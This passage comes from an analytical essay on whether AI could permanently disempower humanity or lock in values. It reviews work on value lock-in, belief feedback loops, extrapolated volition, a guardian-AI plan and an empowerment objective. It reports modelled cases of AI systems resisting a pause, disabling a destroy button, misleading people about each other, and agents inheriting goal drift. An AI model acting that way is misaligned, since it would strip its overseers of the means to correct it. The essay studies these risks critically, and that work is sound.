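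Bales is sceptical about AI takeover. He finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on speculative assumptions, such as that AI systems will have vast ambitions and acquire enormous power. His doubts apply less to gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI system seeking power.

### What would make it permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. By this standard, a society could delegate nearly everything to AI for centuries without being permanently disempowered, as long as it could still take control back. It could also lose that ability within a decade.

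Lost skills would make AI management hard to end, since people could not safely switch off a system that keeps their hospitals running. But they could train new staff first, perhaps with the system as their teacher. So lost skills alone would prolong AI management without making it permanent, unless the system refused to teach or its work had become too complex for anyone to learn. Relearning would be harder under Goertzel's Nanny, since after 200 years no living person would remember a society run by people.

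Losing the means of resistance would be worse. Gradual disempowerment would make strikes, tax revolts and mutinies ineffective. Emigration and foreign help require somewhere beyond the rulers' reach, and a singleton would leave no such place on Earth. People could then know how to run their society and want to, but have no way to take control. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control might let a singleton suppress internal challenges forever.

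People might also stop wanting to change the arrangement, so elections and off switches would remain but go unused. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise economic and political losses, but not cultural ones, because culture forms the preferences they would use to judge the loss. This claim is too strong in general, since people often complain about cultural change, but it is more plausible for slow changes that each generation finds already in place.

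Children often reject what their parents accepted, so a system that relied on contentment to last would have to keep shaping the wants of everyone born under it. Contented people may also be right that the arrangement is good, so their contentment does not prove that the management is permanent. It is not permanent if they could still come to want a different arrangement and bring it about, however long they choose to keep this one.

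## Could one set of values become permanent, and how much would depend on it?

Value lock-in would permanently fix the aims a society is run by. AI systems could manage a society permanently without locking in its values, since their aims could still change from one century to the next. Many rulers have wanted lock-in, but none has achieved it, because rulers die, successors disagree with them, foreign armies invade and inventions upset old habits. Advanced AI might remove all of these obstacles.

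Suppose the pharmacist's government passes a law requiring adult children to look after their ageing parents, and has AI systems enforce it. Today, a later parliament could repeal that law. After value lock-in, the duty would bind her descendants for as long as the system lasted, even if none of them still believed in it.

### The argument that lock-in is feasible

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a detailed case for this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but their argument does not need superintelligence. They count values as locked in if powerful actors are very unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller range than before, even if that range includes several sets of values.

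The argument has three steps:

1. With AGI, people could store even very complicated values exactly, for as long as they liked.
2. Given enough investment, they could build institutions out of AI systems that would interpret those values and pursue them without drifting away from them.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could prevent disruption for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

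These claims are about what would be feasible. Finnveden and his co-authors say little about how likely anyone is to do it, and acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they could not later change.

### Storing values

Writing has let ideas influence people for thousands of years, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about organ transplants. Finnveden and colleagues expect future institutions to store whole minds. An AI could discuss difficult cases at length with an institution's founders and later answer questions on their behalf. The institution would keep several copies of this AI, compare them regularly, and replace any copy that differed from the majority.

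Some invented figures show how well this could work. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of going bad in any year, independently of the others, and a yearly majority vote repairs the bad ones. With five copies, the vote fails only if at least three go bad in the same year. The chance that any three particular copies all go bad in a given year is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance of the vote failing is about one in 100 million a year.

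| Copies | How many must go bad in the same year | Average time until the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 years |
| 3 | 2 | About 330,000 years |
| 5 | 3 | About 100 million years |
| 9 | 5 | About 8 trillion years |

This result requires yearly repair. Without it, about half the copies would be bad after 700 years, and a vote could no longer reliably identify the original.

The result also depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose that 1% of the risk to each copy comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty update that every copy installs. All the copies then fail together about once in 100,000 years, a thousand times as often as five independent copies would. Using nine copies or more would not lower that rate.

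Finnveden and colleagues accept that copies can fairly be assumed to fail independently only from small hardware faults. A meteor that hits a computer damages all of its data at once, so they would spread the copies across the Earth and eventually across space. Distance protects against local accidents, but not against a shared design flaw or an attacker who can reach every site. To keep the five-copy figure, people would need to know that such shared failures happen less than once in 100 million years, and nobody could run a test that long. Perfect storage would also preserve any mistake the founders made in first describing their values.

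### Following them without drift

Two AI systems could store the law about ageing parents perfectly and still interpret it differently. After 500 years, medicine may have ended frailty in old age, and some parents may exist only as digital minds. Any system that enforces the law has to learn about such changes, and learning can alter the values it applies. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions rather than held in a separate part of the mind. If an AGI's values are spread out in the same way, storing the data exactly will not keep them fixed.

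Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each hard case and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also brief several copies differently and let them argue. It could reset working systems often, have other copies supervise them, and inspect their internal computations for signs of changed goals. If the copies' verdict depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, as the pharmacist's choice did, the institution would treat this as a warning that their values had drifted.

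If some idea kept changing the systems' values, the institution could ban it. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophy or technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues admit that every institution that keeps thinking about ethics might eventually reach similar conclusions, wherever it began. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could preserve a wide variety of values. Lock-in may therefore be easiest for people who are content to stop learning, which is a reason to worry about which values would last.

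Existing AI agents give mixed evidence about drift. *Technical Report* (2025) found that every agent tested tended to stray somewhat from its instructions over long tasks, especially under pressure from competing goals, though some strayed much more than others. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents running a simulated hedge fund kept to the goal of maximising profit even under pressure. But after reading the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted in the same way and did not correct course. This resembles the shared failure in the storage example, because one system's error can spread to later systems. A fresh copy would escape the problem only if its briefing did not rely on records from a system that had drifted.

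### Preventing disruption

An institution that kept its values would still have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues consider one with uncontested military and economic power, staffed entirely by AI systems that share its goal. It would not need human soldiers or officials, so it could survive a mutiny or a general strike. It could also afford to watch everyone. They estimate that in 2022 one could rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's for about $10 an hour or less, and they expect the price to fall a long way.

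The institution might not need to watch people that closely. It would have to stop them from acquiring weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, if hearing them could change its AI systems' values. Natural disasters would be a smaller threat. Dust from a supervolcano could block the sun for years and starve people, but machines could run on nuclear power.

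Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that lock-in could last for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up growth and invention could avoid most causes of change. The sun will kill complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, so lasting longer than that would require space travel and bring a greater risk of meeting an alien civilisation or an unforeseen physical event. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments support a probability of at least 20%.

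Finnveden and colleagues consider the storage and disruption steps solid but are less certain about the drift step, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. The drift step also assumes that people can build AI systems with the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. An institution that had already banned its rivals could take its time solving this problem. But if people spread powerful AI before solving it, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned systems to take over rather than ordinary human politics to continue.

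### MacAskill's mechanisms

Even if lock-in is feasible, people today may be unable to affect it predictably. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, discusses the objection that the effects of present actions on the far future may be nearly impossible to predict. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, answers a version of this objection in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that some events this century could have effects as lasting as those of human extinction, though many people think all other effects will "wash out" over time. He counts an effect only if it could easily have turned out otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably makes the future better or worse.

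Some of the mechanisms MacAskill describes would give people more control over what happens after they are gone. An AI could enforce a constitution and regularly consult a stored copy of its original version, which he compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. This could begin without a world government, either within one country or between two countries that sign a treaty AI systems enforce on both.

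Rulers might also stop dying. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Biological immortality alone might matter less than this kind of copying. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways first.

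People might also choose the values of those who come after them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose goals people would design. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's values too. A dictatorship could then do without surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it. A democracy's values could also become fixed. If moral progress depends partly on young people looking at things afresh, a well-meaning generation could end that progress by designing its successors to agree with it.

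Adults could also make their own values permanent. The pharmacist might alter herself so that no later experience could weaken her devotion to her father. If she thought clearly first, that devotion could be her own by Christman's test. Her choice would be a private matter, but the same choice by someone who held power and never died would affect everyone else. The technology could also work against lock-in, since people who can redesign themselves might become more varied than ever. It would make permanence more likely mainly where a few people controlled it or where social pressure pushed everyone towards the same values.

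MacAskill's other mechanisms would reduce disruption. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can, no new invention will upset the existing order. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, borders might never move if territory became much easier to defend than to attack, which he thinks is plausible for star systems. Whoever settled a star system first could then keep it. *Better futures*, the Forethought collection that includes the essay, adds in a footnote that frozen borders alone would not amount to lock-in, because ideas could still cross them.

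### From ten years to forever

A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty years to secure the next forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

The regime could last forever only if its yearly risk of falling shrank so quickly that all the future risk added up to a finite total. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and every period carries a 10% risk of collapse. The regime then has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, but it is still certain to fall eventually. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that it never falls is about 81%. Nobody knows whether any real institution could manage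 this, but opponents would have their best chance of ending the regime in the early periods.

### What would fall by a third?

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The average is 50 and both outcomes are 50 away from it, so the variance is 50 × 50 = 2,500. If it fell by a third, to about 1,667, a well-informed observer in 2100 might put the chance of the good outcome at either 79% or 21%, depending on how the century had gone.

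MacAskill does not derive the figure, which summarises his own judgement about the mechanisms. It is also not enough to guide policy, because people could be sure that this century will move the odds to 79% or 21% without knowing which policies lead to which. They would also need his third condition to hold, that the effects are predictable, and he defends it less fully than the other two. His best example of a predictable effect is that of global dictatorship. He argues that people who seize such power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator need never listen to an opposing argument. It is much harder to say whether immortality or secure borders would make the future better or worse on average.

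If MacAskill is right, the quality of the future deserves more attention relative to survival. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another intelligent species would probably evolve. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space at around 50%. On these assumptions, preventing extinction mostly affects who lives here, and its value depends on whether humans would do better than their replacements. The same is true of preventing an AI takeover, since the AIs would probably build their own civilisation. Calling a takeover a disaster for the long-term future, and not only for the people who lost power, requires judging that civilisation's values to be worse.

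### Lock-in that nobody planned

Beliefs could also become fixed by accident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which AI systems learn what their users believe and repeat it to them with more authority. The users then become more confident, and the systems learn from them again.

In their mathematical model, each person keeps taking imperfect measurements of an unknown quantity and also consults the same AI. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each person's stated belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. Everyone treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice. With M people, the group finds the truth if M × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1. If the product is greater than 1, the group settles permanently on a false answer.

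Multiplying 100 people by two weights of 0.1 gives exactly 1. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product becomes 1.21 and the group goes wrong. New measurements cannot correct this, because real evidence accumulates at a steady rate while borrowed confidence multiplies with every round. A larger group needs less trust to cross the threshold, but its members may also give each other's opinions less weight.

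Qiu and colleagues then had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority about a contested topic. The authority, played by the same model, took its views from the group. On all four topics they tried, the group's opinions became less varied and gathered near one extreme. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and the researchers told them how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows only how such a feedback loop could work.

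The real-world evidence comes from more than 800,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in the users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The pattern was clearer around three dates when a new version replaced an old one, with the trend in variety turning downwards after each by the main measure. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures pointed the same way, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

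They do not yet know why this happened. The data record what people wrote about, so users may have brought different tasks to the new versions without changing their beliefs. The model also requires a true answer to measure, and some questions of value may not have one. Fact-checking, or AI that learns from sources other than its users, could weaken the loop. The hypothesis plausibly explains how a society could become stuck for a time, but it provides little evidence that values could last for a million years.

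### Reasons for doubt

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* responds to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, from the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software "consistently rots" even though it never dies. Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that learning could not change. He therefore thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single AI that rapidly outgrows everyone else and takes over, which he considers unlikely.

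These examples show that lasting a long time is not enough to keep values fixed. But Finnveden and colleagues rely on methods that no firm uses, such as resetting staff to their state on the day they joined and checking every decision with a copy of the founder. Hanson would do better to reply that these methods have never been tried at any scale, and that a civilisation would have to keep them working while everything around it changed. Banning change would solve that problem, but leaders might not accept the poverty and weakness that could follow. Hanson also points out that any power that dominated the Earth would probably face alien rivals in roughly a billion years. That would stop its values from lasting forever, but a billion years would still be long enough for them to matter enormously.

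Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that the argument assumes a remarkable degree of peace, because its third step begins with most of the great powers agreeing to create and arm one institution. He considers this utopian. He also thinks MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that keep a society's values diverse. Writing, for example, greatly increased the variety of ideas in circulation. MacAskill's model of an open age, the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, coincided with the Warring States period, when no empire could impose one view.

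This is a strong reason to doubt that lock-in will happen through a treaty. But one power could also come to dominate without agreement, and Schliesser himself notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting values resulted from conquest. If Schliesser is right that diversity depends on having several independent powers, a technology that let one of them defeat the rest would be especially dangerous.

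### Who decides, and whether the decision can change

Human control does not rule out lock-in, because people can lock in bad values themselves. MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. With AI enforcement, the Pope's successors might have kept the sect from ever returning. Well-meaning people could also make permanent mistakes. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argues that trying to make today's best guesses permanent risks building in errors that nobody can see yet.

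An institution run by AI could still be open to change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. It could prevent a coup and still carry out whatever voters decided. This would protect people only if the institution did not also shape what voters wanted.

Preventing lock-in may itself require some permanence, because a ban on imposing it would have to last. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. Hanson worries that a central body strong enough to protect debate and limit competition would also be strong enough to fix its own values. A ban on permanent rule is still less dangerous than a complete moral code, because it leaves more for later generations to decide, but somebody would have to interpret and enforce it.

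### A hundred generations

A simple calculation shows how much more the ability to revise values can matter than getting the first choice right. Suppose a society must choose the values that will guide it for 100 generations. A generation is good if the values in force are right, and the score is the average share of good generations. For now, assume that a right choice stays right and nobody abandons it.

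Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of choosing the right values for the next 100 generations, and its choice is irrevocable. If it chooses wrongly, all 100 generations are bad, so the expected share of good generations is 0.95. People have only an 80% chance of choosing rightly, but if they correct any error after one generation, a wrong choice makes only one generation bad. Their expected share is 1 − 0.2 × 1/100 = 0.998.

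The people's advantage depends on correcting errors quickly. If each later generation has only a 1% chance of correcting a wrong choice, an error lasts for about 63 of the 100 generations on average. The people's score is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.634 = 0.873, which is worse than the AI's. They score higher than the AI only if each generation has at least about a 4% chance of correcting an error. The table shows the remaining combinations.

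| Who makes the first choice | Irrevocable | 1% chance of correction per generation | Corrected after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.968 | 0.9995 |
| People, right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.873 | 0.998 |

The example gives a reason to prefer choices that someone can correct, but not to prefer human judgement for its own sake, because the AI's choice scores higher in every column. The case for correctable choices grows stronger with a longer future. Even with a 1% chance of correction, the people overtake the irrevocable AI after about 400 generations, or roughly 10,000 years, because only their errors eventually end.

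People who are free to correct a bad choice are also free to abandon a good one, which changes the comparison. If each generation has a 1% chance of abandoning a good choice, quick correction still scores 0.988, but slow correction scores only 0.630, far below the AI's 0.95. If that chance rises above about 5%, the irrevocable AI beats even people who correct their errors after one generation. This is the strongest argument for lock-in, and it explains why someone might want to make basic rights permanent.

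Right choices can also become wrong as the world changes. The law about ageing parents might be good when the government passes it and cruel once nobody grows frail. If each generation has a 1% chance of bringing such a change, the irrevocable AI's score drops to 0.602, because nobody can update its choice. People who correct errors quickly still score 0.988, and even those who correct them slowly now score higher than the AI, at 0.630.

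With either kind of decay, a first choice that people can revise matters less and less over time, as the sceptics say, but the ability to correct errors has a lasting effect. If each generation has a 1% chance of correcting a wrong choice and a 1% chance of losing a right one, about half of all generations will have the right values in the long run, regardless of who chose first. Raising the chance of correction to 10% would increase that share to about 91%.

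All these probabilities are invented, and every bad generation in the example counts as equally bad. An error that killed everyone would leave nobody to correct it, and slavery was a catastrophe for the people who lived under it even though later generations abolished it. If people might make mistakes that large, an AI's better first choice would be worth much more.

Control over human goals affects the long-term future mainly by changing how likely people are to correct mistaken values. An AI that shaped people's goals or managed their affairs permanently could make correction less likely. But human control does not guarantee that correction is likely either, since people tolerated slavery for thousands of years. An AI that showed people such errors and left them free to act could help them correct their values faster than they ever have alone.

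## What arrangements could leave people in charge of their goals?

People can correct mistaken values only if the systems around them allow it. Any arrangement for this must settle who chooses the goals, how people find and reverse mistakes, and what stops the system from shaping what people say they want. For example, if an assistant chooses the first page a pharmacist sees and then asks her what she wants, it has partly shaped her answer.

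### Acting on what people would want

A superintelligence might avoid that problem by acting on what people would want under better conditions rather than on what they say today, as Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", box B, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

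Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wish to be. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky adds the condition that people had "grown up farther together", so the system also has to model how they would influence one another. It acts where the resulting wishes agree, or cohere.

Agreement here is not a majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The system would also need much more agreement to push people towards a particular future than to warn them away from one. Suppose that humanity's distant descendants would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can grasp. Yudkowsky thinks that this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes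 they have. (Later in the same paper, he demotes these rules to possible features of a finished world, because he does not want early compromises to become hard to undo.)

He means the procedure only as a starting point. Its main job is to work out what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or nothing. If the extrapolation showed that people would not want the system to run, it would shut itself down. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

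On one reading, this proposal respects people's authority. Yudkowsky designed it so that the programmers would not write their own moral principles into the machine, and he insists that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He wants the system to set a few background rules that people can understand, and not to manage individual lives. He also expects ordinary voting to replace it as people become wiser and their decisions come to match what they would want on reflection.

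On another reading, it replaces their authority with a forecast. Suppose the pharmacist decides to look after her father, and the system calculates that a wiser version of her would have gone abroad. Yudkowsky gives her present decision some weight, but says the forecast may override it if her future self would predictably be horrified. A machine's prediction of what a hypothetical person would want would then have priority over her actual decision. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of override between human beings. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend's decision should stand, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. He holds that different precautions apply to a machine. That is plausible only if the machine extrapolates well, and people are less able to check this the further it extrapolates beyond what they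 now understand.

The case of Fred suggests a compromise. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help him, including telling him about box B, letting him look inside both boxes, handing him box B, and secretly moving the diamond. All serve the same volition, but only the first two leave the choice with Fred. An assistant could therefore consider what the pharmacist would want on reflection but offer it only as advice.

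That compromise is harder to apply to someone who would have to change a great deal. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in a grid simulation could die out. Education gave the scientist new goals rather than a better-informed version of the hunter's, and a different education would have led to different goals. To help the pharmacist grow wiser, one person might send her to a university and another to a monastery.

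Somebody has to choose which influences the imagined people encounter as they grow up, and perhaps in what order. The problem from the planning case then arises again inside the calculation. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different results, and that somebody still has to decide to leave decisions to humanity.

He also considers letting each person's extrapolated wishes govern only that person's own life. He prefers a collective start because a collective could later choose individualism, whereas separate individuals could not rewrite the rules for dealing with one another. A collective start keeps the rules open to change, but it also allows an extrapolated majority to overrule the pharmacist on matters she regards as her own.

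The other difficulty is that the system is supposed to correct itself by predicting what people would later regret, so if its predictions are wrong, its corrections will be too. Yudkowsky therefore considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He is unsure whether to include one. He points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a judge from that time might have vetoed the society of 2000. A judge with the power to stop a disaster could also stop moral progress, since they may be unable to tell the two apart.

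### Deliberating first

Living people could develop wiser goals themselves. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needs to work out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has defended a similar idea as an ideal to approach, even if the full version is unlikely.

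Under this plan, people choose their goals by debating them, and they can find their mistakes the same way. A society unsure whether to redesign human nature would wait. The pharmacist's great-grandchildren might still be debating the question, but nobody would have decided it for them.

Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that waiting would itself require powerful global control. Most irreversible change comes from millions of people making small choices that fit together, rather than from a single decision that a government could postpone. Languages die out, cities spread and families shrink this way, and after a few decades the changes are impractical to reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, a world government would have to intrude much further into people's lives than one that only prevented nuclear war and pandemics.

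Supporters could reply that only a few kinds of change need to wait. *Pause at least after unipolarity* (2026) advocates a pause, possibly lasting centuries, under something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. Its author hopes that countries would keep their sovereignty except over military matters and building more powerful AI. Culture and law could continue to change, so the proposal avoids much of Hanson's objection. But it concedes his basic point that a pause that long needs a power nobody can defy, and such a power could also shut down the debate it was meant to protect.

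A long debate would not protect people's goals if AI assistants supplied most of the arguments. After a century of the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, people might agree without having reflected well. They would need a way to deliberate without the assistants, or at least with several that did not learn from the same conversations.

In later work, MacAskill drops the idea of a pause with an end date. He argues that people should aim for "viatopia", a society that is on course for a very good future. Unlike a utopia, it doesn't require anyone to describe that future in advance. Such a society would have a low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and good ways of making large decisions together. This requires less control than a general halt, so Hanson's objection has less force against it. But a society can drift off course unnoticed, and people might disagree about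 whether it had, so viatopia still needs institutions that can detect and correct drift.

### A guardian for the outer limits

An AI could provide security while people kept the rest of government. In *AI 2040*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends a course of this kind but does not predict that anyone will follow it. In the scenario, which the group calls "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

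*Astral Codex Ten's Introducing Plan A (2026)*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains the steps. The two countries move almost all advanced chips into data centres that both can inspect. In the mid-2030s, they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and spend years using them for alignment research. Once they are very certain that the systems are aligned, they hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to the AI, which then has the final say over nuclear weapons and can block a coup. Human leaders keep the "policy layer", which covers everyday decisions.

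Unlike an off switch, this division would let the pharmacist challenge the closure of her hospital without threatening the system that guards the missiles. A human government would be responsible for the closure, and she could go to court, protest or vote against it. The division would also make a long reflection easier to sustain. The article argues that people cannot rely on a treaty alone for many decades, and cites the New START arms-control agreement between the United States and Russia. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The planners also assume that about 1.5% of existing chips could stay hidden, enough for a secret project to become dangerous after more than a decade. With a trustworthy guardian in place, people could take until 2100 to decide whether to build anything more capable.

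But the guardian has to tell a coup from a legitimate change of government. A guardian that protected the existing authorities in 1776 would have sided with George III. If it made such a mistake, people could not remove it by force, because its job is to prevent that. They could take the power back only if they had agreed on a procedure in advance and the guardian followed it. Sparrow's complaint about domination therefore still applies to the sovereignty layer, however free people are below it.

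AI advice could also influence the decision to hand over power. In the scenario, voters, politicians and journalists rely on AI forecasters, and the planners hope that trustworthy systems will convince people that the recommended policies will go well. People would then learn about the handover partly from systems like those that stand to receive the power. Under the plan, while researchers are still testing the systems, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the systems do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. A similar check on political advice might help, provided that the AIs doing the checking had not learned the same bias.

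The guardian may not stay limited either. In a discussion titled *AI 2040 Plan A*, someone who worked on the scenario says that the AIs might be competent enough to solve nearly all the remaining philosophical problems, and that people should by then mostly be handing these problems over to them. The writer acknowledges that making AIs this competent may be very difficult. If people handed over questions about what the future is for, they would keep the policy layer but lose much of their say over goals.

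### Giving people power instead of satisfaction

An assistant's objective could also be to increase people's power to achieve whatever they might want, without trying to learn what they do want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes such a system.

They begin with one person and one possible goal, which they define as a set of states of the world. C is the chance that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, given how everyone, including the AI, is likely to behave. A factor γ_h, between 0 and 1, reduces C for every step of delay. A person's power is then

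I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …),

with one term for every goal the person might have. The unit is the bit. If the pharmacist can be sure of reaching whichever of two goals she picks, she has one bit of power, and with four such goals she has two. The parameter ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, so that reliable options count for more. Four goals that she would each reach half the time add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives her no bits at all.

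An older measure, which counts the outcomes a person's actions could bring about, gives a system reason to offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for human error. The table ignores delay and shows what happens when the pharmacist chooses from menus of different lengths. It uses their model of a person who usually picks the option they want but errs more often as the menu grows, with ζ = 2 and an invented level of reliability.

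| Options on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Her power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 |

The system would therefore offer her about six options. A more reliable chooser would get a longer list.

The next step combines different people's power into one score, with extra weight for those who have least. A parameter ξ sets how much extra. If the pharmacist has one bit and her neighbour has three, their combined score with ξ = 1 is 0.68. It would be 1 if the same four bits were split evenly. With ξ = 2, the system could not make up for taking away someone's last bit even by giving unlimited power to three other people who had one bit each.

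Four more parameters govern the system's behaviour over time. They set how much weight it gives to people's later power (γ_r), how strongly it avoids uneven power from year to year (η), how strongly it avoids uncertainty (ρ), and how hard it pursues the score (β_r). Heitzig and Potham advise against maximising the score fully because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspect of power. Someone has to choose all seven parameters and the list of possible goals, so the design shifts human judgement about ends to whoever makes those choices.

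The design removes one reason to persuade the pharmacist. An assistant scored on her satisfaction would gain by leading her to the undemanding office job. Under this design, the assistant gains nothing by doing so, because the office job was already on the list of things she might want. However, the score does not protect her goals. If the assistant turned her against research but left every post open, her measured power would not change.

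The measure also counts a commitment as a loss. Someone who promises to care for a parent for ten years can reach fewer other goals in that time, so the system has some reason to delay helping. Heitzig and Potham expect it to ask for confirmation before irreversible steps, but not endlessly, because a goal it never helped with would stay out of reach. In their example, a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each step of delay takes 1% off the person's score for getting what they meant. The score is 0.89 if the system obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks once more. A second confirmation lowers it very slightly.

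Other predicted effects are more worrying. In a small model, a person can pause the system or destroy it. The system usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if people would press it too often or lose too much while the system was off. The more useful the system is, the stronger its reason to resist a pause, and a superintelligence could be extremely useful. If it resisted, people would lose the means of correcting it when a mistake mattered most.

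The system might also give people false beliefs about one another. If neighbours would all gain from cooperating but distrust each other, it could raise their power by misleading them about each other's intentions. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people expect each other to do and what the system expects them to do. The system could also gain power faster than people do, for instance by publishing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham note that these effects occur only when people's measured power rises as a result, so it is unclear whether all of them are bad. This is a weak defence of the false beliefs, which let people reach more goals but take away their grounds for choosing between them.

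Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the objective on a realistic system, and they ask independent researchers to look for ways it fails. They also mention a more modest use, in which a system pursues some other aim but may not let people's power fall below its starting level. People could then give the system their own goals and use the measure only to detect a loss of power.

### Limiting how far an assistant moves people

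The empowerment measure ignores changes in what the pharmacist wants, but Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment would track them. Their model separates what an AI does from the "interaction structure", meaning how it presents information, frames options and asks questions. Designers and institutions control that structure, which includes the choice of opening page. A regulator or a professional body could therefore make a rule about opening pages without controlling everything else the assistant does.

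They also propose an influence budget. Researchers would estimate how a person's preferences would have developed under some baseline, measure the gap between that and how they develop with the assistant, and add up the gaps over time. Suppose the pharmacist's leaning towards the office job has a score from 0 to 100, and the assistant moves it two points further from the baseline each month. The monthly gaps are 2, 4, 6 and so on, so they total 56 after seven months and exceed a budget of 60 in the eighth.

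This would catch slow steering that no single conversation reveals. But because the budget counts the gap in every period, a single lasting change keeps using it up. If an excellent lesson moved her by ten points and she stayed there, the budget would run out in six months. Kanwal and Tran also set a ceiling on the gap, which they describe as a limit on the speed of change. As they define it, however, the ceiling limits only the distance from the baseline, so an assistant could move her all the way to it in the first conversation.

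Much depends on the baseline against which an assistant's influence is measured. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. With a tutor as the baseline, an assistant would incur no penalty for changing a student as much as a good tutor would. But whoever picks the baseline decides which influences count as normal. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would have developed if left alone is inadequate where addiction or discrimination has already shaped what they want.

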